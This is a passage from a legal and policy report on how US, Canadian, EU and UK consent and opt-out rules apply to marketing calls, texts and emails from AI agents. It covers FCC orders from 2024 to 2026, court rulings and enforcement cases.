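|---|---|
| "Artificial or prerecorded voice" | Yes, if "artificial" includes AI voices, as the FCC ruled in 2024 |
| "Prerecorded messages" | No |
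| "Automated calls" | Unclear: the word could describe the dialing or the voice |
| A phone number with no wording | No, though a court might find no limit either, as in *Bradford* |

Many marketing forms already ask for consent to an artificial voice, because they follow the FCC's written standard. Callers who use those forms can argue that the consent literally covers AI voices, even if the technology improved after the person agreed.

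The opposing argument is that people consent to what they can picture. Someone who ticked a box in 2018 probably imagined a recorded message, which is easy to hang up on. An AI agent answers questions, responds to objections and can ask its own questions. But the same person may also have agreed to calls from the company's sales staff, who do all of this. In that case, an agent combines two things the person accepted separately. They may still not have accepted the number of calls a company can afford when it doesn't have to pay people to talk, or having to guess whether they are talking to a machine.

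The FCC tried to deal with the question in a proposal that it adopted on August 7, 2024. It would have defined an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call that uses computational technology or machine learning, including large language models, to produce an artificial or prerecorded voice or a text. Callers would have had three new duties:

- When asking for consent to artificial or prerecorded calls, or to autodialed texts with AI-generated content, they would have to disclose clearly that it may include consent to AI-generated ones.
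- Where the law requires written consent, the agreement would have to inform people that they specifically authorize AI-generated content.
- At the start of each call in an AI-generated voice, they would have to disclose the use of AI.

The definition is oddly broad. It would cover both a clinic's appointment reminder read by a synthetic voice and an agent that spends ten minutes selling insurance. The person on the phone would probably care much more about whether the machine can respond than how its voice was made. The FCC asked whether it needed a definition at all, since the Act already covers artificial voices.

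The proposed disclosure that consent "may include" AI would also inform people without giving them a choice. A patient who wants recorded reminders would have to accept AI calls too if the small print covered both. The FCC asked whether to require separate consent for AI-generated calls, and whether people should be able to opt out of AI calls while still receiving other robocalls from the same company. It worried that splitting consent could confuse people, because someone who had refused AI-generated calls might think the company was ignoring that refusal when a call came in another kind of artificial voice.

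Many large businesses rely on consents they already hold for a high volume of calls each day. The FCC asked whether to exempt these consents from the new wording, either indefinitely or for a limited time. An indefinite exemption would let AI agents use every consent collected before the rule, including those in resold lists. A limited one would make companies ask people again. The FCC suggested that a disclosure at the start of the call might reduce the harm to people who had agreed to an artificial voice but no longer wanted one. The disclosure would help them decide whether to stay on the line, but it wouldn't prevent the call.

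None of this is in force. The comment period ended in October 2024, and the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists the proposal among its long-term actions with the next step "undetermined". For now, a judge deciding whether an old consent covers an AI agent will have to rely on the wording of the consent form and the 2024 ruling on artificial voices.

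### One sentence, read two ways

Suppose a customer ticks a box beside this sentence: "I agree that Acme Insurance and its affiliates may contact me about my car insurance quote, including by automated or prerecorded calls." In the table, the narrow reading covers only what the customer could see and was likely to expect, while the broad reading covers anything the words allow. The table deals only with scope, not with whether the sentence meets the FCC's standard for written consent.

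| Call | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's recorded message that the quote is ready | Yes | Yes |
| The same message, sent by a contractor for Acme | Yes | Yes |
| A recorded message about the quote from the company that owns Acme | Yes | Yes |
| Acme's AI agent, phoning to talk through the quote | No, it isn't prerecorded | Yes, it is automated |
| Acme's recorded message a year later about a new car policy | No, the quote is long past | Yes, it follows from the quote |
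| An independent agent who bought the lead, selling car insurance | No | Only if "affiliates" means business partners, which *Satterfield* rejected |
| Acme's AI agent, selling home insurance | No | No, the sentence is about a car insurance quote |

The narrow reading permits three of the seven calls. The broad reading permits five, or six in a court that doesn't follow *Satterfield*. If Acme deleted "about my car insurance quote", the broad reading would also permit the home-insurance call in the last row.

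Small stretches of a consent can produce a large one because they multiply. Suppose a person consents to recorded messages from one company about one product. If that consent is stretched to five companies, four products and three technologies (recorded voice, AI voice and text), it covers 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 kinds of contact instead of one. Each stretch might look reasonable to whoever makes it, but the person who ticked the box would recognize hardly any of the resulting calls and texts as something they agreed to.

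Acme has the burden of proving consent, so the narrow reading is the safe one. Whether it is also the more profitable one depends on how likely Acme is to have to pay damages. With the illustrative figures used earlier for resold leads, an AI agent's first call to a fresh lead earns $9.90 on average, while statutory damages are $500 per call. A company that cares only about money would therefore take the broad reading unless it expected to pay damages on at least 2% of such calls. For a 90-day-old lead, where the first call earns 65 cents, the threshold falls to 0.13%. Companies therefore gain the most from stretching consent with the freshest leads, who are also the most likely to remember what they agreed to.

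Acme has an easier way to let its AI agent talk to this customer. Both readings allow the recorded message that the quote is ready, and the message can end with a phone number for questions. The AI agent can answer calls to that number, and Acme doesn't need consent for them because the customer places the call.

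## Can people take consent back once it has been given?

In the United States, people can take back their consent to automated calls, but only from one caller at a time. If a lead generator has sold the same consent to 25 companies, telling one of them to stop leaves the other 24 free to call. The FCC's rules on revocation (taking consent back) bind the company that receives the request, but don't require it to tell the broker who sold it the lead.

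In the earlier illustrative case, 25 companies buy a shopper's details over 90 days, and their AI agents place 115 calls. Suppose the shopper answers each company's first call and asks it to stop.

| What happens after each request | Requests needed | Calls received |
|---|---|---|
| That company stops at once | 25 | 25 |
| That company fits in all its planned calls before it acts on the request | 25 | 115 |
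| Every company with the consent stops at once | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

The last row is a range because the first five buyers tend to call within minutes, before the first request could reach them all. American regulators have focused on how a single caller must treat a refusal, while Canada has a rule that also covers the other companies.

### What "stop" meant in 2024

The FCC had held since 2015 that people could revoke consent in any reasonable way. In February 2024 it turned this into a formal rule and added detail, in the FCC's *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024):

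- *Method.* Using an automated opt-out during a call, replying "stop" to a text, or using the caller's opt-out website or phone number always counted. Other methods, such as a voicemail, could count too, though the company could argue that the one a person chose was unreasonable. A company couldn't insist on a single method.
- *Speed.* A company had to act within a reasonable time, and in ten business days at most. The FCC had first proposed 24 hours, but it accepted that smaller companies needed longer.
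- *Reach.* One "stop" ended all automated calls and texts from that caller that required consent, whatever they were about.

A company could reply with one text asking whether the person wanted to stop everything. If the person didn't answer, the company had to stop everything.

Ten business days is long enough for the AI agent in the example to make all seven of its calls to a new lead. But that is only the upper limit, and a company whose software can update its calling list in seconds would have trouble arguing that two weeks was a reasonable time.

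### Why banks and consumer advocates wanted the same change

The rules on method and speed took effect on April 11, 2025, but the rule on reach, known as "revoke all", has not. Banking and debt-collection associations asked for a year's delay because a "stop" sent to one part of a bank would have to reach every other part, and the FCC agreed four days before the deadline. In January 2026, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) postponed the rule again, to January 31, 2027. By then the FCC was considering whether to change the rule, and several electric utilities had complained that complying would be costly.

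Consumer advocates were wary at first. Saunders and Crotty (2025) reported in *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation* that they had met an adviser to the FCC's chairman that July to raise concerns about changes the trade groups wanted. By September the American Bankers Association and Crotty's organization, the National Consumer Law Center, were jointly asking the FCC to revisit the rule. In June 2026 the two groups and ACA International, the debt collectors' association, proposed a rewrite, announced in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA joins with consumer rights group to protect fraud alerts* (2026).

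Both sides worried that someone who replied "stop" to a payment reminder would also lose fraud alerts and login codes without meaning to. The bankers cited a survey in which 62% of respondents were concerned about losing messages such as fraud alerts. That is weak evidence, since few people would say they didn't mind losing them. An exemption also let banks send some fraud alerts without consent, and a "stop" to a payment reminder wouldn't have ended those. But the exemption covered only phone numbers the customer had given the bank, and it didn't cover login codes.

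In return, the advocates wanted callers to explain clearly what a revocation would cover and how to make one, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Comments* (2026). Dodd Frank Update's *Trades recommend FCC revise 'revocation rule'* (2026) reported that, under the joint proposal, a company could limit a "stop" to one type of message only if it also told people how to stop everything.

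### The October 2026 order

The FCC's order, numbered FCC 26-67, came out on October 1, 2026, and took effect on November 25. It replaced "revoke all" before that rule ever applied. It gave companies the narrower opt-out but left out the condition about a way to stop everything, on which the FCC asked for further comment. According to Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, the main changes are:

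- If someone opts out in response to an informational call or text, the company may stop only that category of informational message.
- If someone opts out in response to marketing, the company must stop all automated marketing calls and texts.
- A company may choose an exclusive way to opt out, provided it clearly discloses the method on the call or in the text. It can choose an automated opt-out during the call, a reply to a text with one of seven standard words, or a website or phone number. It can also offer more than one of these.

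In September, the FCC had published a draft, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). The draft gives examples of informational messages, including payment and appointment reminders, but doesn't define a category. Companies can therefore decide how to divide their messages, and one that sorts them into twelve categories could require twelve opt-outs. In the draft, the FCC accepted that some people would have to opt out more than once and considered the burden minimal. That seems right for a clinic that sends two kinds of reminder, but the rule doesn't cap the number of opt-outs a company can require.

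How much a refusal achieves now depends on whether the call is marketing or informational. For example, if Sovereign Pest's calls about a "renewal inspection" are marketing, one "stop" ends all the company's automated marketing. If they are informational, it may end only the renewal reminders and leave any separate consent to marketing in place.

A marketing opt-out still applies to only one company. The text of the rule refers to "that caller", although one sentence in the draft suggests that a single request would end telemarketing robocalls "from any caller". A shopper whose lead went to 25 companies would have to opt out 25 times.

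### Saying "don't call me again" to an AI agent

An AI agent phones a customer, who says "don't call me again". The agent recognizes this as a request to opt out, but the company has designated its website as the only way to do so. Whether the company may ignore the request depends on the kind of call and what the agent had already disclosed.

| Call in an AI voice | Can the website be the only method? | Does the spoken refusal count? |
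|---|---|---|
| Informational, and the agent clearly disclosed the website | Yes | Not under the FCC's rule |
| Informational, and the agent didn't disclose it | No | Yes, if telling the agent is a reasonable method |
| Marketing | No, the call must offer a voice or key-press opt-out | Very probably, as a do-not-call request |

The marketing row depends on older rules that the order left in place. In the draft, the FCC stressed that a marketing call in an artificial voice must still include an automated opt-out. Telemarketers must also keep their own do-not-call lists, and the new provision on exclusive methods covers requests to revoke consent, not requests to be added to those lists. The FCC planned to propose deleting the rules on those lists in October 2025 but dropped the idea at Commissioner Gomez's request, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing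 to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025). The Consumer Federation of America (2025) defended the automated opt-out as one of the few ways people can stop unwanted calls without a lawsuit or help from the government.

The informational rows don't cover a customer who says "don't call me again" after five seconds and hangs up before the agent mentions the website. The rule requires disclosure "on the call" but doesn't specify when. The sensible reading is that a company can't hold people to a method it hadn't yet told them about, so the spoken refusal should count.

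Companies had a reasonable case for exclusive opt-out methods. Under the 2024 rules, someone could opt out in words that no automated system recognized, so staff had to read the messages and decide what they meant. One commenter told the FCC that some litigants deliberately ignored clear opt-out instructions and used ambiguous phrases in order to sue. The National Consumer Law Center also accepted exclusive methods in its *Reply Comments*, if they were easy and automated, because automated systems can process requests faster. A web form also leaves little doubt about what the person asked for, whereas an agent listening to speech might mistake "I can't talk now" for a refusal, or the reverse.

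But the case is much weaker for an AI agent that can hold a conversation. Companies used to have to pay staff to interpret unusual wording or use software that recognized only a few words. An agent that can answer objections to a sales pitch can also recognize "lose my number" and, if in doubt, ask what the person meant. In 2024 the FCC refused to allow exclusive opt-out methods because they could significantly obstruct people who wanted calls to stop. Sending someone who has just refused aloud to a website does this, because they have to remember the address, find the page and enter their number. In a Texas federal court, *Bradford* would let the same agent accept a spoken "yes" to future calls, so it would be odd if a spoken "no" did not count.

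The National Consumer Law Center had proposed wording that would largely have avoided this problem. It would have let companies require people to use a website or phone number to revoke consent only when the message was left on voicemail, and its provision for answered calls covered only prerecorded ones. A conversation with an AI agent fitted neither description, so any reasonable way of refusing would have worked. The FCC also rejected some requests from companies. Debt collectors can require a written request under another agency's rules, but the FCC refused to let them make that the only way to revoke consent.

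A company that sends customers to a website to withdraw consent is also relying on courts to follow the FCC's rule. After *McLaughlin*, a trial judge could decide that someone who has said "don't call me again" no longer consents, and award $500 for each later call even if the company followed the rule. If the company acts on the spoken refusal, it loses only the chance to call someone who doesn't want to hear from it.

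### Proposals still open

The FCC is taking comments on further changes, with replies due on December 28, 2026.

The joint letter from the banks, collectors and advocates suggested giving companies seven business days instead of ten to act on a revocation, with more time for a company that can show it needs it. The National Consumer Law Center had earlier asked for two. The FCC also asked whether companies that designate an exclusive method for revoking consent should have to act faster than others. They should, because the main argument for exclusive methods was that machines can process those requests quickly.

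Some companies send texts that people can't reply to, which is allowed if each text discloses this and gives another way to opt out. The joint letter's proposal would end the practice. The FCC is asking whether to end it only for marketing, because schools and other public institutions use one-way texts for notices.

The FCC is asking whether a company that limits an opt-out to one category of calls or texts should have to offer a way to end all its automated calls and texts. One commenter opposed this, saying it would be a significant burden and that the TCPA doesn't require it. An electric-utility association wants an opt-out to cover only the phone number involved, not every number on the customer's account.

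A do-not-call request to a telemarketer currently covers the company that called, and covers its affiliates only if the person would reasonably expect it to. The joint letter proposed that an affiliate or division should count as a separate caller if it gets its own consent and always presents itself under its own identity. This would suit a bank whose customer wants to hear from the credit-card division but not the mortgage division. It would also give companies a reason to divide themselves into brands. The Fluent client that sold cruises as "Support First" and walk-in tubs as "Career Advisor" could argue that a refusal to one didn't bind the other, at least if each had its own consent. The Consumer Federation of America made the related point that exemptions for companies someone has done business with grow broader as companies merge and add affiliates.

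Companies benefit from reading "affiliate" broadly when they claim consent and narrowly when someone withdraws it. A fairer rule would use the same list of affiliates for both, so that any affiliate relying on a consent would also have to respect its withdrawal.

### How Canada passes an opt-out along

Canada's anti-spam law comes close to that rule for commercial messages. It lets a business collect consent for companies it can't yet name, and then makes the business responsible for what happens to the consent. The conditions come from the Government of Canada's *An Act to promote the efficiency and adaptability of the Canadian economy* (2010) and the Government of Canada's *Electronic Commerce Protection Regulations* (2013). For a lead generator, they work like this:

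1. The lead generator identifies itself when it asks for consent. It may later authorize other companies to use that consent.
2. Each message from one of those companies must identify the lead generator. It must also let the person withdraw consent from the sender, the lead generator or any other authorized company.
3. The sender reports the withdrawal to the lead generator.
4. If the withdrawal covers other companies, the lead generator must tell them without delay and make sure that they comply.

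Unsubscribe requests must take effect within ten business days, according to the law firm Blaney McMurtry (2014).

A person can withdraw consent from companies they have never heard of by replying to the one that wrote to them, but they have to ask for this. If they withdraw consent only from the sender, the others can continue. The system also depends on the lead generator knowing who is using the consent. Under the Canadian rule, Fenix Media, the first seller of Mantha's lead, would itself have had to authorize QuoteWizard and answer for any withdrawal. If a company like Fenix disappeared, the others might never learn that the person had withdrawn consent.

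The Canadian law may well cover sales calls made by AI agents, but this isn't clear. It excludes recordings sent to a phone and two-way voice conversations "between individuals". An AI agent that composes its replies is neither a recording nor, on an ordinary reading, an individual. If a human employee joins the call, the exclusion for conversations could apply, because it covers conversations that are only partly between individuals.

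A rule like Canada's would help the American shopper even if companies took the full ten business days to act. The first five buyers might still make all 35 of their calls. But if the shopper used the first call to withdraw consent for every company, the 20 companies that buy the lead after 30 or 90 days would get no valid consent with it, and their 80 calls would be unlawful.

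## Which AI outreach do consent rules not reach?

Senders can often avoid the effort of laundering consent by making contact in ways that don't require it. Under US federal law, many marketing texts, nearly all email and many errands by personal AI agents need no consent. The FCC is considering a request to exempt political calls too. Fraudulent callers ignore the rules. Better consent rules could close some of these gaps, but others need different tools.

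| AI outreach | Why US consent rules miss it | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Texts to a list of numbers | The Act covers only texts from a rare kind of equipment | A consent rule for all marketing texts |
| Sales email | The law lets anyone write first | Consent for consumers, opt-outs for businesses |
| Errands by a personal agent | They are seldom marketing | Limits on the number of contacts |
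| Political AI calls to cellphones | The rules cover them now, but the FCC may exempt them | Keeping the consent rule |
| Fraud | The callers ignore the law | Blocking |
| Agents in group chats | Nobody has to ask the other members | Disclosure and limits on storage |

### Texts to a list of numbers

The TCPA requires consent for a text only if the sender uses an automatic telephone dialing system, or autodialer. The Act defines this as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them.

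Noah Duguid sued Facebook after it repeatedly texted him warnings about login attempts on an account linked to his number. He had never had a Facebook account. Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them automatically, but it didn't generate them. Duguid argued that it was still an autodialer because the law's number-generator requirement applied only to systems that "produce" numbers, not to those that "store" them. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Facebook. It held that the requirement applied to both, partly because Duguid's reading would have classified virtually every smartphone as an autodialer.

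Some plaintiffs then argued that a system is an autodialer if it uses a generator to choose the order in which it contacts a stored list. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that the generator must produce the phone numbers themselves.

An AI agent that reads a customer file and decides whom to text does not generate the phone numbers it uses, so it needs no consent under the Act's autodialer rule. Choosing recipients more carefully makes an agent less like an autodialer, even though those recipients have not agreed to be contacted.

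The FCC's new opt-out rules don't help these people either, because the FCC draft applies them to "robocalls", meaning autodialed calls and texts, and calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice. Someone who replies "stop" to any other marketing text has to rely on the do-not-call rules, and a July 2026 ruling made those harder to enforce.

In *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, the plaintiffs complained of texts and calls advertising home sleep tests. They alleged that the texts continued after they replied "STOP" and put their numbers on the national do-not-call list (Husch Blackwell, *Seventh Circuit Rules That the TCPA's Do Not Call Private Right*). The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case, concluding that people can't sue over texts under the private-lawsuit provision in the do-not-call part of the Act. That provision mentions only a "telephone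 call", while the same part of the Act defines a "telephone solicitation" as a "telephone call or message" (American Legal Blogger, 2026).

WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) notes that the decision binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin and doesn't affect state telemarketing laws. The court also didn't decide whether a text is a "call" under the autodialer provisions of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Regulators can still act against texts to people on the do-not-call list.

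Most courts have gone the other way. Squire Patton Boggs' *Unconsented Texts to DNC Numbers* reported that at least twice as many courts had held that texts count as calls for these lawsuits as had held that they don't. Before the decision, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) predicted that a win for Blackstone would conflict with the Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Republican National Committee* and probably force the Supreme Court to settle the question. The text of the Act favors the Seventh Circuit's reading, but the result is odd because the recipient of an unwanted sales pitch has a claim if a person phones but not if an agent texts the same pitch.

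The FCC has limited power to fix this. In May 2026 it dismissed eleven old petitions, including a 2020 request from the National Consumer Law Center for broader texting rules, which *Duguid* had largely overtaken, according to TCPAWorld's *FCC DISMISSES 11 TCPA-related PETITIONS* (2026). That same month Joe Shields petitioned the FCC to declare that a texting system is an autodialer if a person does nothing but click "send" thousands of times an hour. Even if the FCC agreed, courts could disregard its view after *McLaughlin*, and under *Duguid* the answer depends on the system's number generator, regardless of who clicks the button.

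Texting is also cheap. In the earlier example, AI calls at 10 cents each broke even at one sale per 5,000 calls. If a text costs 2 cents (also an illustrative figure), one sale per 25,000 texts is enough. A company that texts strangers can use a bare list of numbers, like the one Voice Broadcasting offered clients for free, instead of paying $4 for a lead with consent attached. Strangers are less likely to buy than those leads, but the company has no consent record to forge, check or defend.

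Congress could close this gap by requiring consent for marketing texts, whatever equipment sends them. The EU already does this, because the ePrivacy Directive's definition of electronic mail includes text messages. A rule that covered only texts sent without human involvement would be weaker, since companies would hire people to press send.

### Email and business phones

The US law on commercial email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, lets a company email anyone who hasn't told it to stop. The company must use accurate sender details and an honest subject line, identify the message as an advertisement, and include a postal address and a working way to opt out. It has ten business days to act on an opt-out. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per email, but only regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue, not recipients.

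States can't fill the gap with their own consent rules. California passed a law in 2003 that required consent for commercial email, but CAN-SPAM overrode it before it took effect.

An opt-out rule made more sense when a company had to choose between one generic mailing and a few carefully written letters. An AI agent can look up every recipient and write each one a different message that mentions their job. If a thousand companies do this, one person can lawfully get a thousand first emails and has to opt out of each one separately. Spam filters catch some of these messages, but they work best against bulk mail that looks alike.

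Businesses also have less protection than consumers from phone calls. The TCPA's ban on artificial voices doesn't cover an ordinary office landline, though it covers some special lines, such as those of hospitals. The national do-not-call list is for residential numbers. Federal law therefore lets an AI agent call an accountant's office landline to sell software without consent, but requires written consent if the accountant's only number is a cellphone.

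The European directive protects individuals and lets each country decide how far to protect companies. Germany generally requires consent for marketing email even to businesses. France lets a sender email a professional address without prior consent if the offer relates to the person's work and they can object. An agent sending marketing email across Europe would need to know each recipient's country and whether the address belongs to a person or a company.

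There is a good argument for letting companies write to other businesses without consent. A new supplier has no customers to ask for consent, and a company that publishes an address for inquiries expects some offers. The argument is weaker for private addresses. A US consent rule like the European one would reach honest senders to those addresses but do little about spammers who already break the law. If Congress required consent for texts but not for email, companies would probably move their AI agents to email.

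### Errands for one person

The rules so far assume that a company is contacting a possible customer. Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, work for an individual, who may want them to ask strangers for a price, a refund or a favor.

Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, describe an AI agent called Liv, which Borges built on Anthropic's Claude model. Liv booked a table by phoning a restaurant, corrected the hostess when she misheard the name, and finished in three minutes. Few restaurants would object to that call, and in the United States a call like it to a landline would need no consent.

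An AI agent's call to a cellphone would need consent even if the call sells nothing. Someone who has an agent call a self-employed plumber's cellphone for a quote therefore depends on the plumber's advertised number counting as consent. The FCC supported this view in 1992, when it said that giving out a number invites calls to it, but a judge could now disagree. It would be strange if asking for a quote risked $500 in damages while a company could freely text ads to the same plumber.

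Neither CAN-SPAM nor the European marketing rules cover a thank-you note, since it sells nothing. On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed the programmer Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. The agent was part of AI Village, a project in which the nonprofit Sage gives AI models computers and goals to pursue. The agents were trying to perform acts of kindness, and this one found Pike's address in public records of his code. Pike responded furiously.

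Requiring consent for such messages would go too far, because people have always been free to write to strangers, and someone has to write first. The problem is the number of messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a town has 20 plumbers and 1,000 households that need one each month.

| | Households ask 3 plumbers | Agents ask all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries in the town each month | 3,000 | 20,000 |
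| Inquiries per plumber | 150 | 1,000 |
| Jobs per plumber | 50 | 50 |
| Inquiries per job | 3 | 20 |

The plumbers have invited inquiries and the households have real jobs to offer, but the plumbers still have nearly seven times as many messages to answer for the same amount of work, and may stop answering. Consent rules can't prevent this because the plumbers have already consented. A limit on how many strangers an agent may contact for one errand would prevent it, and the companies that run personal agents could set one without waiting for a law. For example, an agent might be allowed to ask five plumbers for a quote, and to contact more only if none replies.

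### Political calls to cellphones

Political callers need less permission than sellers. They can make artificial-voice calls to home landlines without consent, according to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*, and the do-not-call list covers only sales calls. Since *Duguid*, they can also text numbers from a list without consent. But they need prior express consent to call a cellphone with an AI voice.

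On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, asked the FCC to lift that requirement for noncommercial political calls by any caller. The proposed conditions copy the landline rules. A caller could phone the same line no more than three times in 30 days, would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list, and couldn't make calls that cost the recipient money (The Dispute Index, *Political AI robocalls without consent*, 2026).

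The group has several arguments:

- AI callers could reach more voters, including in other languages, and make polls more accurate.
- Landline and cellphone rules should match.
- The FCC already exempts some calls about deliveries, bank accounts and medical appointments, and political speech deserves at least as much protection.
- These calls aren't robocalls, because a person starts the dialing and an AI agent then conducts the interview, according to Shepardson (2026), in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*.

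The argument about dialing fails because the ban depends on the voice, however the call is dialed. The comparison with delivery calls is stronger, because the government generally shouldn't favor some speech over political speech. But in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants made a similar complaint, that the TCPA exempted calls to collect government debts but not their own calls. The Supreme Court agreed that this was unconstitutional, but it struck down the exemption for debt calls and kept the ban. An exemption for political calls could face the same objection from charities or anyone else left out.

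Opponents expect many more calls. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, told the Associated Press it would be "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" (ABC News carried the story). Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, warned in the same report that an AI system could make false promises about a candidate. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, raised the privacy concern that voters might not know what an agent does with their answers. EPIC, a privacy group, argued that there is no workable definition of a political call.

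*Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) makes the best argument against the proposed limit of three calls in 30 days. The limit applies to each caller separately, so it does little to reduce the total when many campaigns, committees and nonprofits can call. In a close race with 40 such groups, a voter could lawfully get 120 calls in 30 days. Each group would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, so one that starts calling in the last ten days could make all three calls even if the voter refuses on the first. A voter who refuses every group this way might still get all 120 calls instead of 40.

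A limit on total calls from all groups would work better, but someone would have to count every group's calls to each number. Requiring consent avoids that count and still keeps calls from growing with the number of groups that want to call, because only groups the voter has agreed to hear from may call.

A consent rule could skew AI polls, because people who agree to AI calls may differ from those who don't. But pollsters can still pay human interviewers, who need no consent for an ordinary polling call.

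The FCC's 2024 proposal to require a disclosure at the start of each AI call would also have applied to political callers. The American Association of Political Consultants objected that a voter might hang up during the disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. That is a reason to require the disclosure, since a voter who hangs up on learning that the caller is a machine has made an informed choice.

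The FCC took comments on the petition until October 19, in the same proceeding as Shields's petition. By early December, after the November 3 election, it had apparently not ruled on either. The question remains open because the request described in the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) isn't tied to one election.

### Callers who ignore the law

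A scammer who uses a cloned voice to pose as someone's grandson has no reason to ask for consent, and damages don't deter callers nobody can find. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) put the losses at more than $25 billion a year, nearly twice the FCC's older estimate of the harm from all unwanted and illegal calls.

The FCC has tried to cut off these callers' access to the network. On November 19, 2026, it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, to curb both scam calls and spying (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). A barred firm might still get numbers indirectly, through an intermediary. NCLC wants the phone companies that deliver calls to analyze them and block those that look like scams.

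Blocking can also stop useful automated calls to strangers or customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* gives calls about school closures and medical appointments as examples.

Consent rules can make blocking more accurate, even though criminals don't follow them. Suppose 100 AI calls reach people who have never dealt with the caller, and 20 of them are scams. A phone company that blocks all 100 also stops 80 lawful calls. If a consent rule discourages 70 of the lawful calls, blocking the remaining 30 stops the same 20 scams but only 10 lawful calls. Every exemption that lets honest callers phone strangers in an AI voice makes the scams harder to pick out. Consent rules also help the people who answer the phone, because they can treat an unexpected AI call as suspicious.

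### People who never dealt with the agent

Consent rules also don't cover people who encounter an agent because someone else uses it. Borges put the agent Liv into WhatsApp and Signal group chats with his friends for two months, and the researchers then interviewed twelve group members. In one chat, a friend asked Liv why it hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. The silence hurt her, and no one had told her that the photo was now in a memory store that Borges owned and she couldn't inspect.

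Borges and Gill conclude that agreeing to have an agent in a chat is different from agreeing to let it process the messages there. Their evidence comes from one agent, which one of them built and tested on people he knew, so it can't show how often people misunderstand what they agreed to. But the distinction holds for any agent that stores what it reads. Someone who says "sure, add it" may be picturing a chatbot that answers questions, not one that keeps everybody's messages for one member.

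Marketing rules don't apply to Liv, because it sold nothing. Europe's data-protection law exempts purely personal or household activity. That exemption might cover Borges, but not necessarily a company that stores the data for a user.

Asking everyone in a group chat for permission soon becomes impractical. If ten friends each bring an agent into the chat, each agent needs permission from the nine other people, which makes 90 permissions. A newcomer with an agent adds another 20, ten for the new agent and ten from the newcomer for the existing ones. Either people would approve these requests as automatically as they click through web forms, or one refusal would keep out an agent that everyone else wanted.

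Default limits would protect the group better. An agent could announce itself when it joins, speak only when someone addresses it, and store only its own user's messages. That last limit can be too strict, since an agent booking dinner needs to remember that another member is allergic to nuts. It could keep such details until the dinner is over and then delete them.

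## Does consent hold better when it must name the caller?

Consent that must name the caller is easier to check, but companies can get around the requirement by listing enough names. Britain, Germany and the US Medicare program all tie consent to particular companies. British and German judges have also rejected consents that named the sender, because people had no real choice or couldn't tell what the company would advertise. These rulings have deterred fewer callers than they might have, since British fines can come to a few pence per call or text.

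### Britain: the person must have told the sender

The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 implement the European directive that governs marketing calls in the EU. They let a company send marketing emails or texts to an individual only if that person has "previously notified the sender" that they consent to messages from it, with an exception for existing customers. The rule for automated calls is similar.

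Read literally, this wording rules out bought consent, because the person notified a website, not the sender. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the regulations, came close to that view in 2016, when it warned that "indirect consent will not be enough" for texts, emails or automated calls (Out-Law, 2016). But the ICO's *Using marketing lists* allows a company to use a bought list for these channels if everyone on it specifically agreed to receive that type of message from that company. *ICO publishes new guidance on marketing by electronic mail*, by the law firm RPC, lists what a buyer has to check, including what people were told, whether the form named the sender and whether people had a choice.

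The ICO now seems stricter about automated calls. In July 2026 it stated that people must give consent directly to the caller (ICO's *Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people* (2026)). On that reading, a British company couldn't use a bought lead for AI calls, even if the form named that company. A human salesperson could still phone the same person without consent, unless the person had objected or joined the Telephone Preference Service (TPS), the British do-not-call register.

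### Named on the form, but still without consent

Quick Tax Claims offered to reclaim tax on refunds of payment protection insurance, which British banks had sold to many borrowers. It sent 7.9 million texts in three months of 2023, and about 5 million arrived. People forwarded 66,793 of them to 7726, a free number for reporting spam.

The company had bought the phone numbers from three businesses, and each of them had named it somewhere on its website. In April 2025 the First-tier Tribunal's *Quick Tax Claims Ltd v Information Commissioner* (2025) held that none of the three had obtained valid consent:

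- WRM Media ran prize draws. Its privacy policy filled 30 pages of the court papers, and a list of over 200 partners, including Quick Tax Claims, began on the 16th.
- Ortex Marketing also ran prize draws, and named Quick Tax Claims among the sponsors just below the "submit" button. But visitors couldn't enter without ticking the consent box, and the site didn't explain what kind of marketing they would get.
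- Hudson and Clarke offered insurance quotes. Its privacy policy promised not to share details for marketing without an express opt-in, then listed 58 companies at the very bottom. It described Quick Tax Claims only as a "marketing" company.

Ortex came closest to meeting a simple naming rule, since a careful visitor would have seen who was going to text. It lost because the visitor couldn't enter the draw without agreeing, and couldn't have guessed that the texts would be about tax refunds.

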